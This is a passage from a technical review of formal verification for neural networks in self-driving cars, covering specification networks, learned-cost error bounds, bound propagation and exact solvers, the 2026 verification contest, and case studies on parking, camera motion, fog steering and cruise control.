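A real violation is an image in which a stop sign is visible and f does not decelerate. If the rule has been proved, f decelerates whenever g outputs "yes", so a violation can happen only when g misses the sign. Therefore

P(violation) ≤ P(sign visible) × P(g misses it, given that it is visible)

If 1 frame in 200 contains a stop sign and g misses the sign in 2 per cent of those frames, the bound is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 frame in 10,000. The bound does not depend on the accuracy of f. The proof has replaced a question about the driving network with one about a simpler recogniser, which people can test on labelled photographs.

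At ten frames a second, 1 in 10,000 is about one frame every 17 minutes. Each stop sign stays in view for many frames, so how often the car drives past one depends on how the misses are distributed. If they were scattered at random, the car would nearly always detect the sign in the next frame, but if they all fell on the same faded or half-hidden signs, it could drive past 1 sign in 50 and still meet the bound.

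False alarms don't weaken the bound, but they cause unnecessary braking, because a verified f must decelerate whenever g outputs "yes". If g gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the frames without a sign, f must brake unnecessarily in about 1 per cent of all frames, twice the share that contain a sign.

An engineer could get the same guarantee without a proof by running the specification network g in the car as a checker and braking whenever it outputs "yes". Any g that today's solvers can handle would be small enough to run on board. The proof is more useful when g could not run in the car, for instance because a regulator keeps it confidential.

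The true violation rate depends on what f does with the images that g misses. If f still decelerates in 97 per cent of them, violations occur in 3 frames per million. If f and g have learned the same mistake, the rate reaches the bound of 100 per million. The verifier can't detect a shared mistake, because an image that both networks misread satisfies the rule. If the training and test photographs all come from one collection without snow, the measured miss rate of 2 per cent is too low for a winter road, and so is the bound.

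Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest public repositories of specification networks, and reference networks supplied by regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV. Separate data should reduce shared mistakes but won't remove them, since a sign behind a branch is hard for any recogniser. A regulator's network would at least stop a company from choosing a g that its own f happens to satisfy. If the network were public, though, companies could train f to agree with it, and f might then miss the same objects.

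### Later work

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) studies property-driven training, which converts a logical specification into a numerical penalty and trains the model to reduce it. *NeuroStrata* (2025) applies a similar idea to traffic videos. A network extracts a graph of the objects and their relations over time, and is trained to reduce the mismatch between that graph and a temporal-logic description of the scene. Such training should make proofs easier to obtain, but it does not ensure that the specification is right.

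*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative networks in specifications to represent realistic changes in the input. For example, a generator might add varying amounts of fog to a clear picture, and a verifier would prove that f gives the right answer for every amount. The guarantee depends on how well the generated fog matches real fog, a limitation the work acknowledges.

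Scale remains a difficulty. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), by Manginas and colleagues, deals with networks whose outputs feed a set of logical rules. As Manas and colleagues describe it, the method compiles the rules into a circuit of arithmetic operations, joins the circuit to the network, and passes ranges of values through the combined system. It can show that small changes to an image leave the logical conclusion the same, but it gives up completeness for speed.

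Standard tools were also slow to support these properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) noted that VNN-LIB, the field's common format for properties, handled one network at a time and so could not express a property involving several networks. Engineers can sometimes avoid this limit by combining f and g into one larger network with a shared input.

Neider has since co-written *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that places less weight on verifying the networks themselves. It focuses mainly on the point where perception becomes symbols such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". A wrong symbol can have the correct format and still invalidate every later proof. The agenda calls for perception to pass on its uncertainty and to report "unknown" when its assumptions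 fail. It still treats complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as out of reach.

### Learned costs

A learned cost has the same weakness as a specification network, and a similar bound applies. Let c(s) be the true cost per second of being in situation s, and let ĉ(s) be the learned estimate. For a policy π, write J(π) for the average of c over the situations that π gets into, and Ĵ(π) for the average of ĉ over the same situations. Then

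|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| = |E_π[c(s) − ĉ(s)]| ≤ E_π[|c(s) − ĉ(s)|]

The equality holds because a difference of averages is the average of the differences. The inequality holds because positive and negative errors can cancel on the left but not on the right. We write ε(π) for the right-hand side. If a verifier proves that Ĵ(π) is at most B, the true expected cost is at most B + ε(π).

The stop-sign bound is a special case. The true cost is 1 when a sign is visible and f does not decelerate, and the learned cost is 1 when g outputs "yes" and f does not decelerate. The proof shows that the expected learned cost is zero, so the only harmful error left is g failing to detect a visible sign.

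The E_π in the formula is an average over the situations this policy reaches, so the error must be averaged over those situations too. Developers more often measure the error on recorded human driving. Suppose ĉ is wrong by 0.01 on average in situations that human drivers get into, and a new policy spends 99 per cent of its time in such situations and 1 per cent in unfamiliar ones, where the error is 5. Its average error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.06, which is six times the measured figure. Any change to the policy changes the situations it reaches, so developers must then measure the error again.

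### Why optimisation finds the errors

A planner that minimises a learned cost tends to choose plans whose cost is underestimated. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans. The learned cost is exactly right for 999 of them, and the lowest cost among these is 10. The remaining plan leads to a crash and has a true cost of 100, but its learned cost is 5 because the training data contained nothing like it. The planner chooses this plan, where the error is 95, even though the average error over all 1,000 plans is less than 0.1. Comparing more plans makes it more likely that one of them is badly underestimated.

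The same point can be made for whole policies. Let π̂ be the policy with the lowest learned cost and π* the one with the lowest true cost. Then

J(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + ε(π*) + ε(π̂)

The middle step holds because π̂ has the lowest learned cost. If the best policy drives much like a careful person, data from careful people will keep ε(π*) small. But ε(π̂) can still be large, because the optimisation selects π̂ for its low learned cost, whether or not ĉ is accurate for that policy.

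A learned scorer is likely to make errors near the edge of what is safe. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that when one violation reduces a plan's score to zero, two plans a few centimetres apart can need opposite verdicts. A planner that saves time by passing closer to a parked car will often choose plans near that edge.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of optimising a driving score, although their score was hand-written rather than learned. They first trained a planner to copy human driving, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score on recorded scenes from 0.784 to 0.809. They also let the planner drive in a simulator for 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there on recorded data. In the simulator, its success rate fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent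 and its collision rate rose from 7.8 to 12.2 per cent. When they skipped the copying stage and optimised the original planner directly, the collision rate rose from 4.4 to 24.8 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues traced the failure to the score, which judged a whole planned path even though the car carried out only about the first half-second before planning again. Making the start of a human driver's path 1 metre per second faster changed the score by less than 0.001 on average. The score therefore barely penalised a planner that started each plan slightly too fast, and in the simulator the planner repeated the error with every new plan. Scoring the motion that the car would carry out, and keeping the first segment within the range of human speed changes, raised the success rate to 95.2 per cent.

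Optimising an imperfect score is not always harmful. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the public benchmark NAVSIM, the success rate rose slightly, from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four, behaviour changed abruptly as the models became larger, so tests on a smaller model might not reveal how a larger one would behave.

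### Costs learned from human driving

The usual version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers prefer cheap plans but don't always pick the cheapest. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies it to small vehicles that travel next to each other. Each candidate plan i has a list of features, fᵢ, and the cost is a weighted sum of them, w·fᵢ. The probability that a driver picks plan i is

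P(i) = exp(−w·fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w·fⱼ)

where the sum covers all the candidates. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty on large weights. If drivers pick one plan nine times as often as another, the fitted costs should differ by about ln 9, or 2.2.

The formula depends only on differences in cost, so adding the same amount to every plan's cost changes no probability. Other ambiguities are harder to deal with. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of driving optimal.

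Plans that drivers never choose are the more serious problem for safety. If a plan that ends in a crash is always available and drivers never take it, raising the weight on crashes always improves the fit to the data. The penalty on large weights then determines the final value. Recorded driving is evidence that people avoid crashes, but it can't establish how many minutes of delay are as bad as a crash.

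Near-crashes are scarce in the data too. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, consider it infeasible to find a real dataset in which the recording car is about to hit someone, and suggest simulating such scenes. *SAFER* (2026) adds that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections, so a policy that copies them has no example of how to recover. But bad driving habits are well represented. A cost function fitted to the German motorway recording, where drivers often followed too closely, would treat short gaps as fairly normal.

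Adding explicit information about harm helps. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) train a network to give each of 512 possible paths a cost between 0 and 100. The human driver's path must cost less than the alternatives, by a margin that grows sharply if the alternative hits something or leaves the road. Given a random safe path and a random unsafe one, the network gave the unsafe path the higher cost 86 per cent of the time on the dataset it was trained for, but 63 per cent of the time on recordings from a different car in Germany. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The planner still had fewer collisions on the German recordings than a similar-sized planner that predicts paths directly (0.68 against 2.73 per cent), so a poor ranking can be useful, though it would be a weak basis for a guarantee.

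Abouelazm and colleagues also let outside rules override the learned cost. If a traffic light transmits that it is red, the software raises the cost of any path through the junction to the maximum. This corrects errors about hazards that the rules cover. But a maximum cost makes the forbidden path unlikely rather than impossible, so a proof would need the software to reject the path outright.

### Learned models of other drivers

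Other road users can be modelled in the same way. *SocialTraj* (2025) treats each nearby vehicle as a planner with an unknown reward and recovers that reward by inverse reinforcement learning to predict where the vehicle will go. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a driving policy inside a learned model of how other drivers react to it. Recorded traffic can't provide those reactions, because the drivers in it were responding to the original car.

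Errors in such a model build up over time. Suppose that in every situation the car reaches, the model's probability for any set of next situations is within δ of the true one. Real and modelled traffic can then be matched so that they differ with probability at most δ at each step, and at most Hδ over H steps. The chance of a collision therefore satisfies

|P_real(collision) − P_model(collision)| ≤ Hδ

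With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps (ten seconds at ten steps a second), the gap could be as large as 0.1. A proof that the modelled risk is one in a million would then guarantee only that the real risk is below about 10 per cent. The actual gap may be far smaller than this worst case, but its size can't be determined from the proof.

Experiments also suggest that longer simulated drives are less reliable. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which trains driving policies partly on drives simulated by a learned model, performance improved and then fell as the simulated drives grew longer. Optimisation makes the problem worse, for the same reason as with a learned cost. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that policies can exploit a model's inaccuracies, choosing actions that look ideal in the model but fail on the road. For example, a policy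 might learn to pull out in front of lorries because the modelled lorries always brake.

Seshia and colleagues recommend including the uncertainty of learned numbers in the environment model. For example, the model could allow the probability that a driver gives way to be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, instead of fixing it at 0.8. The verifier would then have to prove the property for the whole range. A wider range is more likely to include real drivers, but it makes the property harder to prove.

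## Proofs about a single network

A verifier can check a trained network without modelling the car or the road. Bound propagation is fast but may be inconclusive, while exact search always reaches an answer given enough time. The best current tools combine the two.

### Bounding a network with two units

Suppose a small invented network takes in one number, s, which is the strength of the fog from 0 (clear) to 1 (thick). Its output y is the change in steering that the fog causes. It has two units of the max(0, …) kind, which the field calls ReLUs (rectified linear units):

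a₁ = max(0, 2s − 1), a₂ = max(0, 2s − 0.5), y = a₁ − a₂

The requirement is that y stays between −0.6 and 0.6 for every s from 0 to 1.

Bound propagation pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that contains every possible output. The simplest version uses intervals. As s runs from 0 to 1, 2s − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so a₁ lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, a₂ lies between 0 and 1.5. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because the interval calculation ignores that a₁ and a₂ depend on the same s. An output of −1.5 would require a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1.5 at once, but a₂ is 1.5 only in the thickest fog, where a₁ is 1.

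A method called CROWN keeps that connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If the weighted sum z that enters a unit can run from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. In the example, the upper lines work out as a₁ ≤ s and a₂ ≤ 1.5s. Putting these into y = a₁ − a₂, with slopes α₁ and α₂ for the lower lines, gives

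α₁(2s − 1) − 1.5s ≤ y ≤ s − α₂(2s − 0.5)

With both slopes at 1, y lies between −1 and 0.5. The slopes can be chosen freely, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best ones. Here they are α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 0.5, which narrow the range to between −0.75 and 0.25, but this still doesn't prove the requirement.

Splitting the input range at s = 0.5 works. For s between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is always 0 and the lines bounding the second unit give 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ s, so y lies between −0.5 and 0. For s between 0.5 and 1, neither weighted sum is negative, so y = (2s − 1) − (2s − 0.5) = −0.5 exactly.

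| Method | Lowest possible y | Highest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 1 |
| Straight lines, slopes of 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Straight lines, best slopes | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Straight lines, input split in two | −0.5 | 0 |
| True range | −0.5 | 0 |

Urban (2024), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, works through a larger example, where the task is to prove that one output always exceeds another. Intervals with some algebra place the first output between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 1, and these ranges overlap. Straight-line bounds narrow the first range to between 2 and 5, which completes the proof.

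Splitting works well with one input but badly with many, because cutting each of 20 inputs in half gives about a million pieces. For images, verifiers usually split on the units instead. They consider the case where a unit's weighted sum is negative and the case where it is positive, compute bounds for each, and keep splitting any case the bounds don't settle. This procedure is called branch and bound.

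### Exact methods

Once every unit is fixed as "on" (its weighted sum is positive) or "off", the network is just a linear formula. An exact method can therefore settle a property by going through the combinations. To prove that y never falls below −0.6 in the example, a solver looks for a value of s where it does:

- Both off: y = 0.
- First off, second on: s is between 0.25 and 0.5, and y = 0.5 − 2s, which is at least −0.5.
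- Both on: y = −0.5.
- First on, second off: s would have to be above 0.5 and below 0.25, which is impossible.

None of the cases goes below −0.6, so the property holds. If the limit were −0.4, the second case would give a counterexample at s = 0.5.

The 2017 solver Reluplex and its successor Marabou rarely have to check every combination. They first solve the linear constraints while ignoring the max(0, …) conditions, then repair the conditions that the solution breaks, and split a unit into its two cases only when repairs fail. NeuralSAT, another tool, also uses failed combinations to rule out later ones. For example, if it finds that two units can never be on together, it skips every later combination in which both are on.

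Mixed-integer programming gives the same problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Each unit gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

force a = 0 when d is 0 and a = z when d is 1. The optimiser first lets d take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but gives only a bound. In the example that bound is −0.75, the same as with the best slopes. It then fixes the d's one at a time. Tight values of l and u help a great deal, because a unit that is always on or always off needs no d at all. This is one reason to run bound propagation first.

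An exact optimiser doesn't always make the whole method exact. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies networks that locate key points on an object, such as the parts of a parked aircraft. It first computes a set that is sure to contain the network's outputs, then uses mixed-integer programming to search that set for key points that are jointly too far from their true positions. If the search finds none, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the set also contains outputs that the network may never produce.

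### Why the worst case is hard

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Most never occur for a given set of inputs, but a verifier that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist, because it could also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

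To turn clauses into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

max(0, C − A − B)

is 1 when the clause "A or B or not C" is false and 0 when it is true. One output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, so a second output adds up max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1) over all the variables. It is 0 if every variable is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is therefore exactly a solution to the clauses. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is for this reason NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

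NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many actual tasks are much easier. VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026 four tools solved all of them.

### Size and speed in the 2026 contest

The contest's main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds, computed on a graphics processor, with branch and bound. A deliberately simple entry that used the same kind of bounds without branch and bound produced 544 proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

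The overall percentage flatters the field a little, since almost a third of the tasks involve text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Results for individual groups of tasks vary widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved by the winner | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
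| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Verification has become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every task within about two minutes, and the winner takes around two seconds on many of them.

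Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner handled a classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those tasks let only a single pixel change. It left 77 tasks open on transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters, because transformers multiply quantities together in ways that straight lines approximate badly. (A lower-ranked tool reported proofs for all 200, which the contest accepts unless another tool finds a counterexample.)

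The traffic-sign result matters most for driving. Two of the three networks classify over 95 per cent of German test images correctly, yet the winner found small changes that altered the answer in 36 of 45 tasks and proved none of the other nine. It completed 66 proofs in 72 tasks on a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and returned 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples on an adaptive cruise control network. Segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, pavement or car, are still mostly too hard to verify. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), formal methods either don't scale to segmentation of high-resolution images or give bounds too wide to be useful.

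Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One network in the contest, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness, classifies 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and a verifier can prove the answer stable for 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, classifies 57 per cent correctly, and a verifier can prove the answer stable for 35 per cent.

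### A parking agent with fixed inputs

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a network that parks a simulated Audi. The group came from the University of Genoa, Audi and a university in Madrid. The network takes 61 lidar distances and some signals from the car over the last five time steps, and outputs the throttle, brake, steering and whether to reverse. It parks successfully in 96 per cent of attempts.

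They picked three moments from successful manoeuvres when other cars were close and defined two dangerous commands for each. With a car on either side, for example, a dangerous command was a throttle of at least 0.9 with the steering at least three-quarters of the way to the left. Marabou reported that the network could not produce any of the six commands.

This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the inputs were fixed at their recorded values. That left only one case to check, and running the network once would have given the same answer. The definition of danger is also narrow, since a throttle of 0.89 with full left steering would count as safe.

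Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the lidar readings and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one scenario, the network gave the dangerous command in 11 per cent of the runs at a moderate noise level. With stronger noise it often kept the car still, which is safer. These runs are useful tests, but a proof would cover every combination of distances within the sensor's error of, say, 2 centimetres. Bellotti and colleagues leave such input ranges to future work.

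### Changes to an image

For camera networks, the usual set contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. This set is easy to describe, but with thousands of pixels the bounds on the network's output can soon become too loose to be useful. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road for a toy car. Several verifiers rejected the network or gave no answer. One computed bounds, but for ε = 0.01 they allowed the centre to be anywhere in the image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive, but the bounds could also be this wide because the verifier's estimate is loose.

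The set also poorly represents how images change on a road. If the camera turns slightly, the edge of a sign moves by a pixel, and some pixels change from black to white. An ε large enough to include that image would include every possible image, nearly all of them noise. No useful network would give the same answer for all of them, so the proof would fail even if the network handled turns perfectly.

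In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) instead describe the images a moving camera would take of a flat object such as a traffic sign. An exact geometric formula gives the position of each point of the sign in the image after the camera turns by a given angle, so each pixel's brightness is a function of that angle. They sample this function, draw straight lines close to it, and move the lines just far enough to guarantee that the function never crosses them.

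The guarantee comes from a limit on how fast the brightness can change. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 at 1 degree and 0.5 at 2 degrees, and can't change by more than 0.3 per degree. Between those angles its brightness is at most

(0.4 + 0.5)/2 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.6

If this limit isn't tight enough, the software adds a sample in the middle.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the contest on 100 images from each dataset, with turns of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 1 metre in each direction. For handwritten digits, they found proofs for 5 to 73 per cent of images, depending on the motion. For traffic signs, they found none for any of the six motions. This was partly due to the verifier, since 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, but the traffic-sign networks had already been fragile under simpler changes in the contest. On a separate network for telling pilots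 whether a runway is visible, they certified 16 per cent of images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for turns of 1 degree.

The method assumes a flat object with nothing in front of it, so it suits signs and road markings better than pedestrians.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Fog and darkness have no such exact formula. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, built their set of images from pairs of pictures in the CARLA driving simulator. At each position along a road, they rendered a clear picture and one with fog, night or low sun, then blended them:

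x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

A verifier then has to deal with one unknown number, as in the two-unit example, even though every pixel changes.

Four networks steered from a single camera while the simulator held the speed at 20 mph. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. On each road, one network was trained only on clear conditions and the other on all four conditions. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888. The networks are small because each was trained to imitate a larger one that nobody tried to verify.

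The safety limit starts from the lane. It is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. A constant steering error Δδ makes the car turn steadily away from its lane, so the sideways offset grows with the square of time:

offset = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

Here v is the speed (8.94 m/s), L is the distance between the axles (3.005 m) and T is how long the error lasts. Setting the offset to 0.668 metres and T to 1.85 seconds gives an error of 0.84 degrees. Dividing this by the 70-degree steering limit gives a tolerance of 0.0120.

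At each position, the verifier bounded how far the blended image could move the steering from its value on the clear image. It split the range of s into 16 pieces because wider pieces gave looser bounds. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues certified a network for a condition if the average steering change over the route stayed within the tolerance, even if s differed at every position. They also drove each network in the simulator for three laps under each condition at full strength.

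| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

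No certified network left its lane, and the verdict matched the drive in 10 of the 12 cases.

The main result is that the arterial network trained only on clear images had its largest average steering errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. At full strength, the error was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so the network would have passed a check of the rendered images alone. But the error reached 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. In the simulator, the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

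The two mismatches, fog and night for the arterial network trained on all conditions, have a different explanation. No uniform strength along the road pushed that network past the tolerance, which is consistent with its clean drives. But the certificate also covers strengths that vary from place to place. By choosing the worst strength at each position, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns with errors of 1.179 and 1.210 times the tolerance. The network therefore did not qualify for either certificate, and tighter bounds would not have changed that. Real fog is patchy, but its density does not follow the exact worst-case pattern. A set in which the strength changes only gradually would be more realistic.

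### How far the steering result reaches

The drives show that the criterion was too lenient at full strength, because the clear-trained network left its lane in full fog and full low sun, where its calculated errors were acceptable. Ghalan and colleagues say the intermediate strengths explain this, but a large error at s = 0.41 can't push a car off course at s = 1. The study does establish that the largest calculated error can lie between two rendered conditions. No one has yet driven the car at those intermediate strengths to see whether it would fail there, but Ghalan and colleagues plan to.

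The blended pictures may not be a good guide to thinner fog either. In real fog, contrast fades exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog lets through 1 per cent of the contrast of a distant sign. Fog of half the density would let through 10 per cent, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy pictures keeps about 50 per cent, so the blend shows distant objects far too clearly. The difference is small for nearby objects. If full fog lets through 81 per cent of the contrast of a lane marking, half the density would let through 90 per cent and the blend keeps 90.5 per cent. Blending day and night pictures similarly fails to reproduce the light at dusk.

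Ghalan and colleagues had good reason to use rendered images at the ends of the range. They first tried a mathematical model of fog, which reproduced the simulator's pictures fairly well but changed the network's steering much more than the rendered fog did. The blends could also change the steering much more than rendered fog would, and they report no comparison with fog rendered at intermediate densities.

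The tolerance depends on the 1.85 seconds, which they chose by looking at when highway laps began to fail, so the highway verdicts were partly bound to agree with the drives. The arterial road is the fairer test because they reused the number there unchanged, and the verdict matched the drive in four cases out of six. At 1.5 seconds, a typical time for a driver to react to a surprise, the highway verdicts would be the same, but the tolerance on the arterial road would rise by about half. The error in fog at s = 0.41 would then fall from 1.01 to 0.66 times the tolerance, and the errors for the two patterns that blocked certificates would fall to about 0.8 times the tolerance. Speed matters just as much, since at 40 mph the tolerance would be a quarter as large.

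Averaging over the route can hide failures. If fog pushed the steering left by twice the tolerance on the first half of a road and right by the same amount on the second, the average would be zero, but the car could leave its lane twice. Ghalan and colleagues adopted the average after a limit on the worst image rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over a few seconds would be a sensible compromise, as it would ignore brief spikes but catch a long drift.

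The criterion also allows fog or darkness alone to use up the whole 0.668-metre margin, although the arterial network trained on all conditions already strayed 0.40 metres from the centre on a clear day. This may be why the certificates don't reflect how well the car drove. It strayed by the entire margin, to within rounding, in low sun, which was certified, but by only 0.30 metres at night, which was not.

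With 133 positions on the arterial road and ten strengths at each, running the network on 1,330 images would find the worst combination. The criterion is an average, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each position. Ghalan and colleagues point out that there are 10¹³³ combinations, which they call impossible to sample, but this comparison overstates the proof's advantage because sampling them all is unnecessary. The proof does add coverage of every strength between those ten.

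The calculation treats each picture separately, at positions fixed in advance, so it leaves out the closed loop between the car and its surroundings.

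## Proofs about the moving car

A proof about a moving car has to cover the whole closed loop, and there are two main ways to do this. Reachability analysis computes every state the car could be in at each moment, usually over a few seconds. The alternative is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every later step preserves, so it holds for a trip of any length. Reachability analysis is almost entirely automated, whereas a person usually has to devise the invariant.

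### Computing where the car can go

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to compute these states, called the reachable set, one step at a time. The verifier starts from a set of states, such as all those with a speed of 30 to 30.5 metres per second and a gap of 59 to 62 metres. Bound propagation gives the range of commands the network could issue in those states. The equations of motion then give a set that is sure to contain every possible next state, and the verifier repeats the process from that set.

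If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the car is safe for the whole period. The computed sets are usually larger than the exact ones, which are generally intractable to compute for neural networks and nonlinear motion. An overlap with the unsafe states therefore does not prove that the car can reach one.

A real car also keeps moving between commands. To account for this, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's command at the start of each control interval, then computes the motion over the interval with the command held constant. Like many tools, it represents the states with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error range.

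An invented example shows how the error grows. A car starts up to 0.2 metres to either side of the centre of its lane, and at each step the network moves it back by half its offset. After one step, the car is at most 0.1 metres from the centre. A verifier that handles the network and the car separately finds an offset within ±0.2 metres and a correction within ±0.1, and adds them to get ±0.3, because it doesn't track that the correction always points towards the centre.

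Straight-line bounds preserve the connection between the offset and the correction. If they show that the correction is always within 0.02 metres of half the offset, the largest possible offset after each step is half the previous one plus 0.02 metres.

| Steps | True largest offset (m) | Separate ranges (m) | Straight-line bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
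| 2 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.675 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.519 | 0.045 |

With separate ranges, the verifier can't rule out that the car has left its lane after five steps, although the car is almost exactly in the centre.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that existing tools that push sets of states forward step by step lose too much precision, while those that encode the network and the car's motion as one mixed-integer program can't handle large networks. Their method computes linear bounds for the network and the motion together, across all the time steps. When the bounds are too loose, it splits either a unit of the network or a range of states. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but still call scalability "the central obstacle", because the best solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics used in real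 autonomous systems.

### A cruise controller and a small amount of drag

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses reachability to check a cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 units. The controlled car is travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, 59 to 62 metres behind another car, when that car suddenly brakes at a commanded 5 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at its starting speed. If the car in front started at 29 metres per second and the controller didn't slow the car behind, a gap of 59 metres would shrink to almost nothing in those five seconds.

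Tran and colleagues first used linear equations of motion, with no air drag. They proved the car safe when the starting speed of the car in front was between 27 and 30 metres per second, and found violations when that speed was between 24 and 27. They then added a small drag term, which made the equations nonlinear. The result was "unsafe" at every starting speed they tried, including those they had proved safe without drag. The nonlinear checks were about 23 times slower on average, taking roughly five minutes for each range of starting speeds.

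"Unsafe" here means that the gap can fall below the required distance, for example to 51 metres when the limit is 52, even if the cars don't collide. The result shows how much a proof can depend on a detail of the model. Tran and colleagues found it surprising and attributed it to training the network on the linear model. At 30 metres per second, the drag term reduces a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s², or roughly half a metre of travel over five seconds, and it slows both cars. So the controller must have been very close to the limit even without drag, or the two models must have differed in some other way.

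### A racing car with laser measurements

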